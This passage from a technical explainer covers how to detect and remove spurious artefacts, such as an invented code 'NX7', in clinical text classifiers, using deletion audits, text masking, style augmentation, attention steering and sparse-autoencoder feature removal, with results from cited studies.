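For the clinic, the developers would have to give TOKI the name of the disease, since the label "positive" does not describe a letter's content. TOKI would probably flag a letter in which "NX7" contributes 2.35 and the symptoms 0.847. It might also flag a letter that relies on an unfamiliar medical abbreviation, and it would accept one in which the symptoms contribute more than the code. Explaining 2,000 letters with LIME would also be slow, taking about three days at the speed reported for the hate-speech model on a laptop.

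### An audit of the new letters

The insertion test gives the hospital a more direct way to check the new batch:

1. List the tokens that occur in both the new letters and the training letters.
2. Measure each token's insertion effect, and keep those that change the log-odds by at least 1.
3. Delete each remaining token from the new letters that contain it, and run the classifier again.
4. Count the predictions that change.

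In this invented example, "review" fails the second step, but the table includes it for comparison.

| Token | New letters containing it | Insertion effect (log-odds) | Predictions changed by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "NX7" | 60 | 2.35 | 18 |
| A symptom word | 150 | 1.90 | 70 |
| "review" | 800 | 0.08 | 5 |

Deleting "NX7" changes a prediction only if the letter's other words give a probability between 8.7% and 50%. Of the 60 letters, 18 fall in that range, 36 are below it and 6 are above. The code still raises the probability in the other 42 letters, which matters if doctors use the probabilities to decide which patients to see first.

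The same deletion changes no predictions on the six training letters, because their other words already give a probability of 70%. Someone who checked only those letters for changed predictions would conclude that the code was harmless.

Deleting the symptom word changes far more predictions than deleting the code does, so staff at the second hospital still have to explain what "NX7" means there. In a transformer, the deletion test needs control tokens, as the insertion test does.

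If deleting a meaningless token changes a prediction, the classifier relied on that token, but its original prediction may still have been correct. The classifier classified all 18 patients as positive because of the code, but some of them may have the disease. If all 18 are healthy, deleting the code corrects 18 errors and raises accuracy on the batch by 0.9 percentage points. If 3 have the disease, deletion corrects 15 errors and creates 3, for a gain of 0.6 points. If all 18 have it, accuracy falls by 0.9 points. The letters and predictions are identical in all three cases, so no calculation on them alone can distinguish the cases.

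Comparing different classifiers has the same limit. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) aims to raise an alarm only when a shift makes the model worse, and one family of methods for doing this uses disagreement between models. A copy of the clinic's classifier without the code would make the same predictions as the original on the six training letters but different ones on 18 new letters. This disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which classifier is right.

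### Using a few labels

Developers can sometimes estimate accuracy on the new documents by giving more weight to old labelled documents that resemble them. This works if the mix of documents has changed but the correct label for a given text has not. It would fail badly for "NX7". The code is 50 times as common in the new letters, so each of the six old letters containing it would count about 50 times. The classifier correctly labels all six as positive, so the estimate would make the code look reliable.

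A doctor could instead label the 18 letters whose predictions changed, which would show how many errors the code causes and prevents in this batch at the classifier's usual threshold. Those letters are not typical, so the hospital would need a random sample to estimate overall accuracy. With 200 labelled letters and an accuracy of about 90%, the standard error would be 2.1 percentage points. That sample would contain only about two of the 18 letters, too few to replace the targeted check.

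Unlabelled letters can improve an error estimate based on a small random sample of labelled ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks a model's error rate using one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples at each step. The general method is to estimate the error from predicted labels and correct the estimate with the true labels. In the paper's image experiment, a separate model predicts the labels used to score the deployed classifier's answers as right or wrong, since the classifier's own labels would always agree with its predictions. If the separate model had learned the same meaning for "NX7", it would add little information about letters containing that token, and the correction would depend on the few that a doctor had labelled.

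## Does removing the artefact make the classifier more reliable?

Removing an artefact improves predictions on text from a new source only if the remaining evidence predicts the label better there than the artefact does. Developers can remove the artefact from the text, the training signal or the model's internal features. Each approach requires different knowledge in advance and can fail in different ways.

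| Place of removal | What developers must know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Which words or templates to delete | Real evidence disappears too, or related text takes over |
| Training signal | Each document's source or style, or which words are real evidence | Rewriting changes medical facts, or the model keeps using the artefact |
| Internal features | Which features represent the artefact | A feature also carries real evidence, or a rare code has no feature of its own |

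### What removal can gain and lose

Suppose the artefact decides the prediction for a share m of the documents. It gives the right answer for a proportion a of them at the original source and b at the new one. After removal, the classifier gets a proportion c of them right at either source. Accuracy then changes by

m(c − a) at the original source, and m(c − b) at the new one.

With m = 10%, a = 95%, b = 50% and c = 80%, removal lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points at the original source and raises it by 3 at the new one. If the artefact still works well at the new source (b = 85%), removal lowers accuracy there too, by half a point. Accuracy also falls at both sources if removal deletes so much real evidence that c drops to 45%, which is below both a and b. The validation score can therefore fall whether removal succeeds or fails, and telling which has happened requires labelled documents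 from another source.

For "NX7", the validation score gives no warning in either direction, because the code decides predictions only at the second hospital.

The 2020 paper *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* gives three reasons why removing an artefact can lower accuracy. The real evidence may be too noisy on its own, or removing the artefact may damage it. Even without these problems, a model with more weights than training examples may generalise differently once the artefact is removed.

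An invented example illustrates the third reason. A severity score counts two symptoms, fever and rash, and a template prints one line per symptom. Some training patients have a fever, but none has a rash. The linear model that fits these patients with the smallest weights gives a weight of 0.5 to fever and 0.5 to the number of lines. For a patient with only a rash, it predicts 0.5 instead of 1. A model trained without the line count predicts 0, which is worse. But at a hospital whose template prints no such lines, removing the line count corrects the prediction for a patient with only a fever from 0.5 to 1.

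### Deleting text

Deleting a token works poorly if the rest of its template stays. If the developers delete one of the ten template tokens in the earlier example and retrain, the weights of the other nine rise, and together they add 2.28 to the score, down from 2.35 for all ten. Deleting the whole template solves this problem, but they need to know what text the template printed.

Hospital software often records which templates and earlier notes went into each note. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a tool that uses these records to find matching passages of at least 50 characters. It deletes the template text and keeps only the first copy of repeated passages. It also deletes sentences and paragraphs of at least 50 characters that occur in more than five patients' notes. "NX7" is too short for either rule, but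 the second would delete a long printed line containing it if the six letters belonged to six different patients, the minimum for that rule.

TRACE removed 47.3% of the text in a sample of 1,000 patients' records. Two physicians judged that the notes' authors had written only 0.3% to 6.6% of the removed template characters, although they couldn't classify another 7% to 16%. Removing the text hardly changed the AUC, which went from 0.747 to 0.751 for heavy bleeding after childbirth, from 0.802 to 0.803 for readmission at Stanford, and from 0.712 to 0.708 for readmission in MIMIC-III.

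These scores suggest that the classifiers didn't need the deleted text when tested on the same group of patients they were trained on. But the models read only the latest 32,000 tokens of each record, so deletion also made room for older notes, which could have offset a loss in performance. Cahoon and colleagues trained and tested separately on each group of patients, and leave performance across hospitals to future work.

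Masking words involves a similar trade-off. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) reports the best score on ordinary test data when words are masked in 30% of the training examples, and on deliberately altered data when they are masked in 50%. Heavier masking can remove real evidence along with the artefacts. Ordinary validation would favour 30%, even if the new documents resembled the altered ones.

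Reliability depends on which words are removed as well as how many. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) trained a second classifier to distinguish genuine from spurious words, then deleted words in order of their predicted probability of being spurious. This improved worst-case accuracy, but the second classifier needed examples of both kinds of word.

### Words that give away a discharge

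Some words predict the label because staff have already made the decision that the classifier is supposed to forecast. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (Cho, Bow and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, called temporal leakage, in notes from one hospital. Its classifiers predicted whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. They were trained on 1,251 patients, validated on 313 and tested on 392.

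To find leaking words, they fine-tuned a clinical version of BERT and calculated SHAP values on the training notes. They masked a word only if its attribution was in the top 1% and it was on a list of discharge-related terms they had written in advance. The list keeps symptom words from being masked, but it also prevents the method from finding an unexpected code such as "NX7". They then retrained the models on the masked notes.

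The table gives the results for the model that used only text. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Recall | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.07 |

After masking, the model missed more next-day discharges, but its probabilities were more accurate. Losing three points of AUC may be worthwhile if the hospital wants a forecast before doctors have planned the discharge. If the plan is already in the notes and the hospital only wants to know who will leave, masking removes useful information.

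The results for models that combined text with other patient data are harder to interpret. After masking, three of the four classifiers predicted no next-day discharges at the usual threshold of 50%. The Brier score of one of them, LightGBM, fell from 0.09 to 0.02. However, the reported precision implies that only about 4% of the patients in the masked comparison went home the next day, compared with 22% in the original one. Predicting each group's average next-day discharge rate for every patient in it would give a Brier score of about 0.04 in the masked comparison and 0.17 in the original. The change in patients could therefore explain much of the apparent improvement, and perhaps the lack of positive predictions too.

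The choice of notes may have created another leak. For patients who went home the next day, Cho and colleagues used only notes from the day of surgery. For those who stayed longer, they used notes up to two days before discharge. A phrase such as "postoperative day 3" could therefore appear only in the second group, and masking discharge terms would not remove that clue.

### Rewriting notes in another style

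Balancing the label rates changes the training signal but not the text of the notes. The backdoor adjustment tested by Ding and colleagues does the same. Another approach is to add versions of each patient's note in other caregivers' styles, all with the original label. If these versions preserve the medical content, style no longer predicts the label.

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, call their version CATO. In their main clinical experiments, they changed the vectors that represent the notes instead of the words. To estimate how caregiver c would have written patient i's discharge summary, they used

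x̂ᵢ(c) = xᵢ,pre + (xⱼ − xⱼ,pre)

Here xᵢ,pre is the vector of an earlier note about patient i. Patient j had similar medications and laboratory results, and c wrote that patient's discharge summary, xⱼ. The bracketed difference is the change from patient j's earlier note to that summary. The method assumes the same change would apply to patient i. If patient j recovered and patient i did not, the estimate can mix a medical difference with a difference in style.

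To test CATO, researchers trained models to find medical conditions in clinical notes from MIMIC-III, then tested them on i2b2-2010, a collection they treated as data from another hospital. CATO did not help on MIMIC-III, so a developer choosing by that score would have had no reason to use it. On i2b2-2010, it raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8, averaged over five runs. It also improved the division of notes into sections on a private collection.

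Another version prompts a language model to rewrite the text. Feder and colleagues tested it on restaurant reviews, after selecting training reviews so that mentioning food correlated with the rating at 0.72. The table gives accuracy with the original and the selected training data.

| Training method | Original data | Planted correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighting | 0.84 | 0.68 |
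| Unguided rewriting | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| CATO | 0.84 | 0.75 |

CATO lowered accuracy by one point when there was no planted correlation to remove and raised it by 11 points when there was one. Unguided rewriting lowered accuracy in both cases, so adding new text does not help by itself.

Rewriting clinical notes carries a greater risk. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*, asked small language models to change only the style of MIMIC-III notes. The rewritten notes kept 47% of the original medical terms and added new ones equal to 62% of the original number. With synonyms counted as the same concept, they kept 72% and added 38%. Larger models might do better, but a fluent note can still contain wrong facts.

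Their remedy is to have a medical model list the terms that the language model must preserve. If the list includes a share r of the important terms, the language model changes listed terms with probability ε and unlisted ones with probability p, then the expected share of damaged terms is at most

rε + (1 − r)p

With r = 80%, ε = 10% and p = 50%, damage falls from 50% to 18%. In the experiment, the list raised the share of preserved terms to 79%, but the share of preserved concepts only to 73%. A medical model that misclassified "NX7" as a medical term would also protect the artefact.

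BERT's accuracy in predicting readmission was 72.1% without extra notes, 73.0% with the style-only rewrites and 75.7% with the protected terms. Another model, Qwen-3, predicted length of stay slightly worse with the style-only rewrites than without them. These tests used only MIMIC-III, which comes from one hospital, so they don't measure how breaking the link between style and label would affect predictions elsewhere.

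### Steering attention towards the evidence

Developers who know what the real evidence looks like don't have to identify the artefact. People can highlight the words that justify each label, and training can push the model's attention towards them:

total loss = classification loss + λ × attention loss

The attention loss measures how far the model's attention is from the highlighted words, and λ sets how much influence this loss has. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared steering attention towards the highlighted words with steering it towards randomly chosen ones.

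On ordinary datasets for sentiment, hate speech and political stance, steering with random words often helped as much as steering with the highlighted ones, both on the original data and on new collections. Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that steering adds noise and so prevents overfitting. To test this, they trained models on shuffled labels, which contain nothing useful to learn. Models without steering soon began to memorise the labels, while models with either kind of steering did not. Better scores on new data therefore do not prove that a model has learned to use the highlighted evidence.

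The highlighted words mattered more when the researchers planted a strong artefact. They changed the punctuation in some of 500 film reviews so that exclamation marks went with praise and question marks with criticism. The table gives macro-F1 when 25%, 50% and 75% of the training reviews had the changed punctuation, in that order. For each model, it shows results for one of the several loss functions they tried.

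| Model and test reviews | No steering | Random words | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 0.89 / 0.83 / 0.55 | 0.86 / 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.90 / 0.86 / 0.83 |
| BERT, punctuation reversed | 0.07 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.27 / 0.07 / 0.01 |
| DeBERTa, ordinary | 0.89 / 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.95 / 0.94 |
| DeBERTa, punctuation reversed | 0.51 / 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.52 / 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.30 / 0.37 |

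At the highest dose, the highlighted words raised BERT's score on ordinary reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, but BERT still misclassified almost every review with reversed punctuation. Steering trained the model to use real evidence when the artefact was missing, but the model still followed the artefact when it was misleading. DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, was less affected by the artefact but also made many errors when the punctuation was reversed.

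SHAP explanations barely changed with steering, so they would not have revealed the improvement. Larger values of λ helped on the reversed reviews, but the hospital couldn't choose λ this way without negative letters containing "NX7".

Developers can also set the effect a word should have. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) estimates a word's true effect on the label, then trains the model to match it. This is less drastic than deletion for words such as "not", which a classifier may need but rely on too much. On toxic comments and film reviews, existing methods tended to raise accuracy on minority groups but lower overall accuracy, while this method achieved a better balance. The right effect for "NX7" is zero, but developers have to know that before they can set it.

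### Subtracting features inside the model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets developers remove a pattern that has no fixed wording, provided that one of its features represents the pattern. *SAEBench* (2025) scores such removals on data in which a spurious attribute, such as gender, predicts the label, such as a person's profession:

score = (A_removed − A_base) / (A_ideal − A_base)

A_base and A_removed are the classifier's accuracies on balanced data before and after the artefact is removed, and A_ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the desired label. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, removal has closed half the gap between A_base and A_ideal.

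A general SAE may have no feature for a rare pattern. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) therefore trained specialised SAEs for particular subjects. In a test on biographies, removing gender-related features with a specialised SAE gave 12.5% higher worst-group accuracy than doing the same with a general one. However, the researchers chose the features using balanced labelled data, which the hospital doesn't have for "NX7".

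Mu and Chen developed CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning) for clinical notes, where nobody has labelled the artefacts in advance. It has four steps:

1. Train an SAE with 8,192 features on the activations of a clinical language model, using 200,000 MIMIC notes.
2. Show another language model the ten passages that activate each feature most strongly, and ask whether the feature is an artefact and whether it relates to mortality. Repeat this three times.
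3. Select the features that all three runs label as formatting or privacy placeholders unrelated to mortality.
4. Subtract those features' contributions at one layer while fine-tuning the layers above it.

For token t, the new activation is

h̃ₜ = hₜ − Σ zₜ,ⱼ dⱼ

where hₜ is the original activation, zₜ,ⱼ is the strength of artefact feature j, and dⱼ is the direction that the feature adds to the activation. Everything else passes through unchanged, including information that the SAE failed to capture. This protects real evidence, but it also leaves any uncaptured part of an artefact for the later layers to learn.

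Mu and Chen tested CAST on 49,832 MIMIC-IV discharge notes. The task was to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital, which occurred for about 3.7% of the notes. They compared two clinical models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, applying the subtraction at layer 8 or 11. For another comparison, they deleted visible artefacts from the notes before fine-tuning, but they don't specify which text they deleted. Each cell gives AUC, then AUPRC. TopK and Matryoshka are two types of SAE.

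| Model and layer | Plain fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from text | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 / 0.231 | 0.855 / 0.245 | 0.858 / 0.246 | 0.838 / 0.246 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 / 0.209 | 0.823 / 0.185 | 0.843 / 0.236 | 0.842 / 0.236 |
| Longformer, 11 | 0.867 / 0.265 | 0.857 / 0.265 | 0.874 / 0.270 | 0.864 / 0.251 |
| Longformer, 8 | 0.856 / 0.243 | 0.837 / 0.230 | 0.852 / 0.236 | 0.853 / 0.252 |

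Deleting artefacts from the text raised the AUC in one of the four settings and lowered it in the other three. The TopK version of CAST beat deletion on both AUC and AUPRC in every setting, but sometimes by very little. Compared with plain fine-tuning, CAST significantly improved the AUC in four of eight comparisons and the AUPRC in none. All the runs used one random seed, so the significance tests don't account for variation between training runs.

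CAST's F1 gains look larger, between 0.015 and 0.12 at a threshold of 50%, but none was significant when Mu and Chen chose each model's threshold on validation data. CAST also improved the Brier score in seven of eight comparisons, to between 0.05 and 0.16. But predicting the average risk of 3.6% for every patient would score better, at about 0.035, so none of these models produced good probabilities. The training procedure gave deaths much more weight than survivals, which probably pushed the predicted risks too high. Recalibrating an ordinary model might achieve much of this improvement.

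In a further experiment, removing artefact features from ClinicalBERT improved its predictions, while removing the same number of mortality-related features made them worse, which supports the choice of features. The labels are not always reliable, though. The feature that pushed one CAST model most strongly towards predicting death responded to a "soft" abdomen, which is a normal examination finding. This feature might reflect which patients get a detailed examination or how doctors record the examination. A language model given only medical words would probably not label such a feature as an artefact.

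Mu and Chen also applied the trained models to 42,548 MIMIC-III notes. With TopK, the AUC rose in three of the four settings and fell in the fourth. But MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital, and the SAE's training data included notes from both. Mu and Chen say this was not a test of distribution shift. They did not test CAST at another hospital, so they have not shown that it makes a classifier more robust to a new source. Fomin did test on new sources, where setting flagged SAE features to zero hardly helped.
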